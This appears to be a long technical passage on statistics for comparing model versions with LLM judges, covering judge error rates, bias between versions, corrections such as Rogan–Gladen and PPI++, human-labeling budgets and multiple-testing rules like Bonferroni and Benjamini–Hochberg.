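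Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing a judge (the usual name for a language model that grades text) by J instead of by plain accuracy. In one of their cases, two judges graded a set of answers of which 8.3 percent broke the rules. One judge had an accuracy of 90 percent and a J of 0.49, and the other had an accuracy of 85 percent and a J of 0.61. The more accurate judge missed 43 percent of the violations and would preserve less than half of any difference between two models. The other judge makes more false acceptances, which add noise. At that rate of violations, the two judges would have about the same chance of detecting a small difference, but the one with the higher J would give a less distorted estimate of its size.

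### A judge that caught one defect in five

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares an automated check with a full human reading of transcripts from an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The check is built into the system, includes a language model as judge, and decides whether each conversation passes. In one batch it caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. Pooled over batches, it caught about 18 percent of the recurring problems. The samples are small and come from one agent, and this percentage is not quite a sensitivity, which counts individual cases rather than recurring problems. Still, a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.18 and no false acceptances would measure a true gap of 20 points as 3.6 points. A check that flags nothing would find no difference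 between any two models.

The judge model had flagged many of the defects. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about a suspected bug, and 114 of these described trouble with confirming an order or with the contents of the cart. The scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so 113 of the 114 went under brand voice. The pass-or-fail verdict did not depend on the scores, and a conversation failed only when the agent hung or broke a fixed rule. The low catch rate is therefore weak evidence about how well language models read, but it shows how much the results depend on the question the model is asked. A company can guard against the same fault by reading the verifier's explanations for a sample of its rejections.

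A judge that scored one reply at a time also could not detect some defects. When a customer asks about caffeine and then says "just confirm my order", only the earlier turns show which order that is. A verifier that is given only the last reply will have low sensitivity for any predicate that depends on earlier turns.

People miss defects too. When two annotators read the same 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

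### When the verifier errs more on one version

Now suppose the two versions use slang equally often, in 12 percent of answers, but the new version writes longer ones. A longer answer contains more words that the verifier might mistake for slang. If such mistakes occur at a constant rate per word, answers about two-thirds longer are enough to lower specificity from 0.90 to 0.84. With sensitivity still 0.85 on both versions, the measured shares are:

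old version: 0.85 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.190

new version: 0.85 × 0.12 + 0.16 × 0.88 = 0.243

The measured gap is about 5 points, all of it due to the verifier's bias. With 500 answers from each version, z is about 2.0, which passes a single test at the 5 percent level but falls short of the 3.5 that the company needs when it tests 200 hypotheses. With 5,000 answers from each version, z is about 6.4, and the false hypothesis passes easily. More data shrinks the standard error but not the verifier's bias, so the false hypothesis looks more certain as the sample grows.

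Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. If the true shares are 20 percent for the new version and 12 percent for the old one, and the verifier's specificity is 0.90 on the new version's answers but 0.83 on the old version's, the verifier accepts 25 percent of both.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a rule that covers all these cases. For each version, the verifier's bias is the share of answers it wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects:

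bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p

The measured difference between two versions is the true difference plus the verifier's bias on the new version minus its bias on the old one. Epidemiologists have known this problem since the 1950s as differential misclassification. A verifier with good overall accuracy can still have different biases on the two versions.

Crayton's own data compare prompts instead of models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer marked the answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, was a respectable 0.916, but it wrongly marked between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of harmless answers, depending on the prompt. With 48 answers per prompt, some of that spread may be chance. In a larger check on 300 matched cases, the scorer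 found 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. Two language models used as reference raters both found an increase of 2.3 points, which is compatible with zero. The scorer and the raters agreed on the direction of two other comparisons. No people labeled the answers, so the reference ratings could also be wrong.

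Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares two models on exam questions with known answers. On biology, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw decisions of two judge models put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. For one of them, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On mathematics the two models were almost tied, yet both judges put Gemma significantly behind, by about 4 points. (Formulas that use human labels can undo part of this damage.)

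A judge can err more on one model because it shares that model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect is strongest for models from the judge's own provider. It should be smaller for simple predicates, such as whether a response contains slang, because these are easier to judge than whether an exam answer is correct.

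The size of the problem varies greatly with the predicate. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions, using 18 models, 37 labeling tasks from the social sciences and 2,361 hypothesis tests. The risk was about 5 percent for detecting humor, but it exceeded 65 percent with some models for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Tests using these labels missed between 31 and 59 percent of real effects, depending on the size of the model. Neither accurate labeling nor careful prompting removed the risk.

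Longer texts don't always make a verifier less accurate either. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), judges generally became less accurate on longer texts in three of six datasets, but in another some judges became more accurate. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared answers by two model families, one of which wrote 2.3 times as much as the other. Judges with a clear list of criteria gave both almost the same average score, 0.875 and 0.868. Because the effect of length varies, a company has to measure its verifier's errors for each version, and ideally for each predicate that matters.

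### Checking the verifier against people

In an early check published in 2023, Zhong and colleagues compared their verifier's validity scores with scores from crowdworkers who judged the same predicates. The verifier was Flan-T5, a Google model that they had trained further on crowdworkers' judgments.

| Predicate | V from the verifier | V from crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| "argues for a path forward" on immigration (Obama's speeches against Trump's) | 0.35 | 0.16 |
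| "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" (Trump's speeches against Obama's) | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| "has an informal tone" (texts that one of two language systems misread) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| "mentions lack of legroom" (reviews of two airlines) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| "mentions children or family" (women's happy moments against men's) | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Across the discoveries Zhong and colleagues checked, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 71 percent. The verifier ranked the findings in roughly the right order but usually overestimated their size by about a factor of two. They called its scores "informative yet unreliable".

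If the verifier had made errors at the same rate on both sets of text, its scores would have been too small, so something else made them too large. Selection is part of the cause, because the verifier's scores, unlike the crowdworkers', come from the discovery data on which the system chose its hypotheses. But chance can't explain much of the gap between the verifier's and crowdworkers' scores. For the "path forward" predicate, the gap is 0.19, while the published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.02 for the verifier's score. More likely, choosing hypotheses by the verifier's scores favors predicates on which its mistakes widen the difference. Crowdworkers' errors would also shrink their scores, so the true values may be somewhat above 0.16.

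Newer models do better on clear cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified about 96 to 97 percent of items correctly, but only about 60 to 70 percent of the ambiguous ones. More detailed instructions raised accuracy on the ambiguous items from about 62 percent to about 66 percent. A predicate like "is condescending" is likely to produce many ambiguous cases, while "includes a table" produces few, so an overall accuracy of 97 percent measured on one doesn't apply to the other.

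On some tasks people disagree as much as models do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had two people and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sort the same 100 propositions by type. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The two people had a kappa of 0.45 with each other, and the model's kappas with them were 0.45 and 0.68. The model was as reliable as the people, but their agreement with each other was modest. When people can't agree on whether a predicate holds, its wording needs to be clearer before any verifier can test it.

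### Hiding the source and swapping the order

Several precautions make unequal errors less likely. The simplest is blinding, which the company already does by hiding the version names from the verifier. Pope and colleagues do the same, and treat the verifier as a noisy measuring device. Crayton recommends also hiding the hypothesis and its expected direction from raters. The company can do this easily, because the verifier can judge whether an answer "includes slang" without being told that the new version is expected to use more of it.

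Blinding is incomplete when the style of a text reveals which model wrote it. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that finds differences in style, or "vibes," between two models. In a comparison of Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the vibes could be used to predict which model wrote which answer with about 80 percent accuracy. A verifier could pick up on the same cues.

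VibeCheck has two language models judge which of two answers to the same prompt has more of some trait, such as friendliness. Language models often favor an answer because of its position, so each judge makes every comparison in both orders. If a judge's verdict depends on the order, the system records a tie for that judge. It then averages the two judges' scores and rounds. If one judge picks an answer and the other ties, the result counts as a difference. If they pick opposite answers, it counts as a tie.

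Without the swap, the order of the answers could produce a finding by itself. Suppose the new version's answer always comes first, and the judge picks the first answer on a tenth of all pairs only because of its position. If those pairs are really ties, the new version gains 10 points. Choosing the order at random for each pair takes half as many judge calls as swapping and also removes the bias on average, though it leaves some noise. The company's verifier reads one answer at a time, so it has no order to swap.

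The verifier also needs a way to mark a predicate as not applicable. Otherwise it must give a yes or no on, say, the coding style of an answer that contains no code, and its guesses may differ between the two versions. VibeCheck counts such pairs as ties, which avoids false differences but lowers the average score of differences that appear on few prompts. It discards any vibe with an average score below 0.05, so if only 4 percent of prompts involve code, it would discard a difference in coding style that appeared on every one of them. The company can avoid this by deciding from the prompts alone where a predicate applies, as it does for any other condition in a hypothesis.

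Another precaution is to use different models as proposer and verifier. If one model does both jobs and counts every mention of a doctor as a warning, it will write a false hypothesis and then confirm it. VibeCheck uses GPT-4o as the proposer and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B as judges, so one judge is from the same family as the proposer. A verifier from another company is only a partial safeguard, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

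### Two verifiers can agree and both be wrong

VibeCheck measures how well defined a vibe is by the kappa between its two judges, and drops any vibe below 0.2. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

This is a sensible screen for vague wording, since a vibe that two judges can't agree on is probably unclear. But 0.2 is a low bar. If half of all answers have a property, and two judges make independent errors and are each right 72 percent of the time, their kappa is about 0.2. Each judge's J is then about 0.45, so the measured difference would be less than half the true one. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that their inexpensive judges are often wrong.

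A high kappa doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose two verifiers each have the sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.90 from the slang example, and 12 percent of the answers they check contain slang. Their kappa is about 0.39 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. The verifiers are equally accurate in both cases, but the pair that agrees perfectly is less useful because the second verifier adds no information. Collot and colleagues point out that agreement measures consistency between raters, while comparing models requires accuracy against the truth.

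Real judges share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the design-effect formula, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier judges from different providers shared nearly as many errors as judges from the same provider.

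The errors of frontier models and smaller open models were almost uncorrelated, so adding a weaker model makes the judges' errors more independent. But the majority vote of eleven judges of both kinds was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three frontier judges alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of grading system agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

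The company can use a second verifier to cheaply find unclear predicates and odd cases for people to read. If the two verifiers disagree on many of the new version's answers but few of the old version's, that is a warning that their error rates may differ between versions. Agreement on both versions is weaker evidence that the verifiers are accurate, because both may mistake the same words for slang.

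To show that the errors are equal, people have to label answers from each version separately. Crayton estimates that about 20 answers without the property from each group are enough to detect a difference in false acceptance rates as large as 3 percent versus 33 percent. Detecting a 10-point difference, from 20 to 30 percent, takes about 290. By a similar calculation, detecting the fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.84 four times out of five takes about 490 slang-free answers from each version, but the company's test set contains only about 440.

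## Correcting measured rates with human labels

Showing that a verifier errs equally often on both versions takes hundreds of human labels. The company can use those labels better by estimating the verifier's errors and correcting the result for them. People label a random sample of the answers, the verifier judges the same answers, and the company compares the two sets of judgments to estimate how far the verifier's shares are from the true ones. This calculation treats the human labels as correct, so the labelers need clear predicates and an agreed way to settle disagreements. Like the verifier, they shouldn't know which version wrote an answer.

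### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. They rearranged the formula for the measured share to give the true share:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The slang verifier has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, so the denominator, Youden's J, is 0.75. It flagged 25 percent of the new version's answers and 19 percent of the old version's. The corrected shares are (0.25 − 0.10)/0.75 = 0.20 and (0.19 − 0.10)/0.75 = 0.12, which match the true shares. The correction increases the difference between the versions from 6 points to 8.

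The formula can give impossible values. If the verifier flagged 8 percent of a set of answers, the corrected share would be about −3 percent, because a verifier with a specificity of 0.90 is expected to flag at least 10 percent of any set. Negative estimates are usually reported as zero. When J = 0 the formula has no solution, because the verifier flags the same share of answers whatever the true share is.

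In practice the company doesn't know the sensitivity and specificity. It estimates them from the labeled answers, and those estimates have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a variance that includes both sources of uncertainty:

variance = [ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/n₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/n₁ ] / J²

m is the measured share among n answers that only the verifier has read, p is the corrected share, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labeled answers without and with the property. The first term shrinks as the verifier reads more answers, but the other two shrink only as people label more answers. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms.

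Suppose the verifier reads 500 of the new version's answers and people label 200 others, 40 of which contain slang. The table gives the margin of a 95 percent interval around the corrected rate of 20 percent, in percentage points.

| Sensitivity, specificity | J | Margin if the error rates were known | Margin with error rates from 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | ±4.1 | ±5.3 |
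| 0.85, 0.90 | 0.75 | ±5.1 | ±7.7 |
| 0.80, 0.80 | 0.60 | ±6.8 | ±11.5 |
| 0.70, 0.70 | 0.40 | ±10.6 | ±19.1 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20 | ±21.8 | ±40.3 |

An analyst who treats the estimated error rates as exact would report the margins in the third column, which are too narrow in every row. If the company didn't use the verifier and just took the share of slang among the 200 labeled answers, the margin would be ±5.5 points. In the last column, only the best verifier has a smaller margin.

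Lee and colleagues simulated a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. Intervals around the raw share almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the verifier's two kinds of error canceled. Intervals from the formula above, with small adjustments for small samples, contained it about 95 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues also show that the best mix of labeled answers with and without the property is usually uneven, and suggest first labeling about ten of each kind to estimate that mix. In the slang example, the best mix is about 3.4 slang-free answers for each one with slang, and a random sample gives four, so adjusting the mix would gain little.

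### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the labels and uses the verifier to improve them. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) describe the version now in common use in *PPI++*. For the new version's slang rate, it works like this:

1. People label 200 randomly chosen test answers and find slang in 42, or 21 percent.
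2. The verifier reads the same 200 answers and flags 56, or 28 percent.
3. The verifier also reads 500 other answers from the same source and flags 125, or 25 percent.
4. The analyst calculates a weight λ from how closely the verifier's decisions follow the people's.
5. The estimate is 0.21 + λ × (0.25 − 0.28).

The verifier flagged more of the labeled answers than of the others, which suggests that the labeled sample happens to contain a little more slang than usual. The method therefore lowers the human figure. The weight determines by how much:

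λ = covariance of the two sets of decisions / [ (1 + labeled/unlabeled) × variance of the verifier's decisions ]

If the verifier accepted 36 of the 42 answers with slang and 20 of the other 158, λ is about 0.45 and the estimate is 19.6 percent. Setting λ to 0 would leave out the verifier's judgments and give 21 percent. Plain PPI, the original method, always sets λ to 1, which would give 18 percent.

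For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, however bad the verifier is, because the verifier's bias appears in both of its shares and cancels. This holds only if the labeled answers are a random sample of the answers the company wants to describe, so they should come from the test side, not from the discovery answers that suggested the hypothesis.

The same calculation works directly on the difference between versions. Each labeled prompt gets a score of 1 if people find slang only in the new version's answer, −1 if they find it only in the old version's, and 0 otherwise. The verifier's decisions are scored the same way. Applying PPI++ to these two sets of scores keeps the pairing by prompt and corrects for verifier errors that are more common on one version.

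### Which estimate is more precise

The next table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, for the new version's slang rate, using 200 labels and the slang verifier.

| Method | 500 verifier-only answers | Unlimited verifier-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| PPI++ | 2.3 | 2.0 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the last three rows come in this order for any imperfect verifier that is better than chance, provided the samples are large and the labeled items are a random subset. In its simulations, intervals from PPI++ were typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than those from plain PPI. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

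Another test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, judged three pairs of models, with 41 to 49 human labels per pair. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about 90 percent of the time. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which covers most of the range from 0 to 1. But an ordinary 90 percent interval from 41 to 49 labels alone is only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, and at that quality they seem to have added nothing to the labels.

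The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the verifier's decisions and the human labels. With unlimited verifier-only answers, PPI++ reduces the variance of the human average by a fraction ρ². The slang verifier has a ρ² of 0.48 on the new version's answers, so PPI++ is about as precise as the human average would be with nearly twice as many labels. The verifier helps less when the behavior is rare. If only 2 percent of answers contained slang, ρ² would be about 0.11 with the same sensitivity and specificity, because most of the answers the verifier flagged would not contain slang.

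With few labels, PPI++ can do worse than using the labels alone, because the analyst has to estimate λ from those same labels and errors in λ add noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Used as a rule of thumb for yes-or-no data, it is easy to meet with a few hundred labels and a decent verifier. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", which is true in the limit of many labels.

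A second problem arises when the analyst uses the same labels to set λ and to measure the uncertainty. The reported interval is then always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In an experiment by Mani and colleagues with 20 labels and predictions that correlated at 0.81 with the truth, such intervals contained the right answer only 87 percent of the time. Cross-fitting fixes this by estimating λ on each half of the labels, applying it to the other half and averaging the two results. However, it requires a higher minimum correlation, about 0.10 for 200 labels.

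A better signal from the verifier also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that using the verifier's probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can materially change the precision of the corrected estimate. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and PPI++ improved on its competitors only marginally. Using the model only for comparisons where its judgments tended to match people's did significantly better.

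### One label set for both versions, or one for each

Unlike PPI++, the Rogan–Gladen correction relies on sensitivity and specificity, which describe the verifier, so in principle the company could measure them once on the old version's answers and use them for every later version. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the verifier's decision depends only on whether the property is present, so that only the share of answers with the property may differ between the labeled and the new answers. In their simulation, Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased and PPI did not when the true share was 50 percent in the test data and anywhere from 25 to 75 percent in the labeled data.

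If the company uses the same error rates for both versions, the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by J. Dividing by J increases the standard error by nearly the same factor, so z barely changes. Shared labels can therefore correct the size of a real difference but can't be used to show that a difference is false. In the earlier case, the new version's longer answers produced a false gap of about 5 points. Correcting both shares with the old version's error rates widens that gap to 7 points, while correcting each share with its own version's rates gives the true 12 percent for both.

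Fiedler found the same on real data. On the biology questions, where the true difference was 4.8 points in favor of Gemma 3 and the judges' raw decisions pointed the wrong way, the shared correction made matters worse:

| Correction (judge: Mistral Large) | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from one model | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
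| Rogan–Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its confidence interval missed the true value. It used no more human labels than the shared correction, because it had labels for both models on half as many questions. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, and PPI++ estimated a gap within one point of zero. The shared correction again reported a significant lead for the wrong model, 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

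Fiedler proposes comparing the verifier's J on the two models before sharing labels. If an interval for the difference in J excludes zero, the company should not share them. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing, since the interval for the mathematics questions included zero too. Sharing makes most sense for a predicate that leaves little room for style to mislead the verifier, and for a long series of similar versions, where the company has already checked the error rates on several of them. In a first comparison of two versions, each needs its own labels. PPI++ doesn't remove this need, because it becomes Rogan–Gladen when forced to share labels, as Fiedler shows.

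### The case for using labels alone

*Large Language Model Hacking* makes the strongest case against relying on corrections. The study had language models relabel texts that people had already labeled, using several prompts per task and producing 13 million labels. For each hypothesis, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, it compared two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. A conclusion from model labels counted as wrong if only one of the two analyses was significant at the 5 percent level, or if both were significant but in opposite directions.

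By this measure the best models gave wrong conclusions about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about 50 percent. These figures average the error rates for hypotheses with and without an effect in the human labels. Even when the models detected a real effect, their estimates of its size were off by 41 to 77 percent on average. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. This is a good reason for the company to settle on the verifier's model and instructions before the test.

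The study then tried 21 ways of using human labels, combining three ways of choosing which texts people label, three ways of using the labels and, if model labels were also used, three ways of choosing the model. With 100 human labels alone, about 10 percent of the hypotheses with no effect came out significant. Mixing in uncorrected model labels raised this to 30 to 40 percent. The method of choosing texts made little difference.

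Two correction methods related to PPI also reduced false positives, and one of them reached the intended rate of 5 percent with as few as 100 labels. But they missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 labels, using the human labels alone gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20 percent.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared two corrections with expert labels alone, judging each by how close its estimates came to those from the full set of expert labels. PPI came closer than expert labels alone at every number of labels tested. Design-based supervised learning, one of the two corrections in the hacking study, came closer than PPI in almost every case, but it was sometimes unstable for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

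Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. The hacking study counts wrong decisions about significance, which were most common near the 5 percent threshold, where a small change in an estimate reverses the decision. Its "no effect" category also includes real differences too small to reach significance in the human labels. The benchmark, like most of the theory, deals with errors in the estimates themselves. The conditions also differed. In about half of the hacking study's tasks, the whole dataset had fewer than 2,000 texts, which left few unlabeled texts for a model to label, whereas the company can generate as many answers as it likes.

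No side defends using the verifier's rates without correction. The evidence favors PPI++ over human labels alone when the company has a few hundred labels, a verifier that agrees well with people on this predicate, and many more answers for the verifier to read. Otherwise, using labels alone is simpler and works about as well. The company should choose a method before it sees the test results, because running both and reporting the more favorable result would add another source of false findings.

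### Spending the labels on a shortlist

The verifier's error rates differ between predicates, so human labels for slang don't show how well it detects unrequested warnings. Testing 200 hypotheses would therefore require too many labels to be practical. The table shows how many prompts people would have to label per hypothesis to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 12 to 20 percent. The calculation assumes the verifier's error rates for slang, a very large number of answers labeled only by the verifier, no correlation between the two answers to a prompt, and a significance threshold of 5 percent divided by the number of hypotheses. People label two answers per prompt, one from each version.

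| Hypotheses tested | Prompts per hypothesis, labels alone | Prompts per hypothesis, PPI++ | Total human decisions with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 775 | 435 | about 175,000 |
| 20 | 550 | 310 | about 12,400 |
| 4 | 395 | 220 | about 1,800 |

The company should therefore use the verifier alone to shorten the list, and keep nearly all its human labels for the hypotheses that remain. It ranks the 200 hypotheses by the verifier's results on the discovery answers, where the only harm from a mistake is a lost lead. For the most promising hypotheses, people read perhaps 20 answers from each version, including some that the verifier accepted and some that it rejected. This sample is too small to measure error rates precisely, but it can reveal an unclear predicate or a biased verifier while the company can still reword the hypothesis.

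The labeling budget determines the length of the shortlist. A company that can pay for 2,000 decisions should test about four hypotheses properly instead of 20 hypotheses with 100 decisions each. The longer list would leave only 50 prompts per hypothesis, and an estimate from labels alone would then have a standard error of about 7 points, nearly as large as the difference the company is looking for. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating sample sizes, and the results match the ordinary sample sizes when the verifier is useless. A company interested only in differences of 20 points or more needs far fewer labels per hypothesis and can test a longer list.

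Some hypotheses on the shortlist can get more labels than others. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) notes that the uncertainty left by a limited set of labels depends on the residual, the part of people's decisions that the verifier's decisions don't predict. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies the same allocation problem for survey questions. A vague predicate such as "is condescending" will need more labels than most, and the small samples from the discovery answers give a rough first estimate of how many.

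For the final test, people label both versions' answers to the same randomly chosen test prompts, and the company applies PPI++ to the differences. The shortlist must be final before anyone runs the verifier on the test answers. If the company instead runs the verifier on them for all 200 hypotheses and has people label answers for only the 20 with the largest gaps, it has made 200 comparisons, and the threshold has to allow for all of them. It can report the other 180 with their raw measured differences, marked as leads that no person has checked.

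## Testing hundreds of hypotheses at once

The usual 5 percent threshold works badly when most of the proposer's hypotheses are false. Suppose 190 of the company's 200 hypotheses are false and 10 are true, and the test detects each true one with probability 0.8. At a threshold of 0.05, the company accepts on average 8 of the true hypotheses (10 × 0.8) and 9.5 of the false ones (190 × 0.05). About 54 percent of the accepted hypotheses are then false.

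The threshold limits the share of false hypotheses that pass. The share of passing hypotheses that are false also depends on how many were true to begin with:

false share of the list = threshold × F / (threshold × F + power × T)

F and T are the numbers of false and true hypotheses, and power is the probability of detecting a true one. In the earlier example, T was 40 and 20 percent of the list was false. If T were 2, 86 percent of the list would be false. Nobody knows T in advance, so the company needs a rule that doesn't require it.

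### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose the company has tested only ten hypotheses. The table ranks them by p-value and gives the threshold for each under two of the three standard corrections. The third, Bonferroni, sets the threshold at 0.005 for all ten.

| Rank | The new version more often… | p-value | Holm, 5 percent | Benjamini–Hochberg, 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds a warning nobody asked for | 0.00004 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
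| 2 | uses headings | 0.002 | 0.0056 | 0.02 |
| 3 | ends with a question to the user | 0.0058 | 0.0063 | 0.03 |
| 4 | includes slang | 0.011 | 0.0071 | 0.04 |
| 5 | apologizes | 0.052 | 0.0083 | 0.05 |
| 6 | includes a table | 0.057 | 0.0100 | 0.06 |
| 7 | cites sources | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.07 |
| 8 | thanks the user | 0.31 | 0.0167 | 0.08 |
| 9 | gives an example | 0.48 | 0.0250 | 0.09 |
| 10 | uses the first person | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.10 |

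The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005 here and 0.00025 for the full 200. Each false hypothesis then has at most a 0.5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one false hypothesis among the ten passes is at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. The company accepts the first two hypotheses.

Holm's method starts at Bonferroni's threshold and relaxes it after each acceptance. The company compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The slang hypothesis fails because its p-value, 0.011, is above 0.05/7, so the company accepts three hypotheses. Relaxing the threshold is safe because each acceptance is either correct, which leaves fewer hypotheses that could produce a false alarm, or wrong, in which case the familywise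 error has already happened. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer hypotheses. Bonferroni's main advantage is that its fixed threshold makes it easy to plan a sample size.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. The company chooses the rate it can tolerate, here 10 percent, and compares each p-value with its threshold, starting from the bottom of the table. The p-values 0.80, 0.48, 0.31 and 0.12 are all above their thresholds, but 0.057 is below its threshold of 0.06. The company accepts that hypothesis and every one ranked above it, six in all. The fifth is accepted even though its p-value of 0.052 is above its own threshold of 0.05.

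Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, write the method in a form that shows why it works. If the company accepts every p-value up to t, it should expect at most m × t false acceptances, where m is the number of tests. Dividing by the number accepted gives an estimate of the false share:

estimated false share = m × t / number accepted

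At t = 0.057 this is 0.57/6, or 9.5 percent. At t = 0.12 it would be 1.2/7, or 17 percent. Benjamini–Hochberg uses the largest t that keeps the estimate within the limit. (Proofs that it works assume that the tests are independent or related in a particular positive way. Bonferroni and Holm need no such assumption.)

Correction also makes true hypotheses harder to accept. The next table uses the same 200 hypotheses, 10 of them true. Its last column shows how much more test data the company would need to detect 8 of the 10 again.

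| Rule | Threshold | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted | False share | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 54 percent | 1 × |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10 percent | about 0.002 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 10 percent | 1.9 × |
| Bonferroni, 5 percent | 0.00025 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 3 percent | 3.0 × |

Pope and colleagues plan their tests with a similar calculation. To detect an AUC of 0.62 four times out of five, they need 144 verifier judgments at a threshold of 0.05. Dividing that threshold by their 135 hypotheses lowers it to 0.00037, and they then need 412 judgments.

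The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on how many real differences the data contain. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with the version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of the 135 hypotheses passed at a 5 percent FDR. With that many passing, the p-value cutoff was about 0.04. If only one hypothesis had passed, its p-value would have had to be 0.00037 or lower.

### Leads and decisions

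Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of leads that engineers will follow up. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it because it is less strict than Bonferroni.

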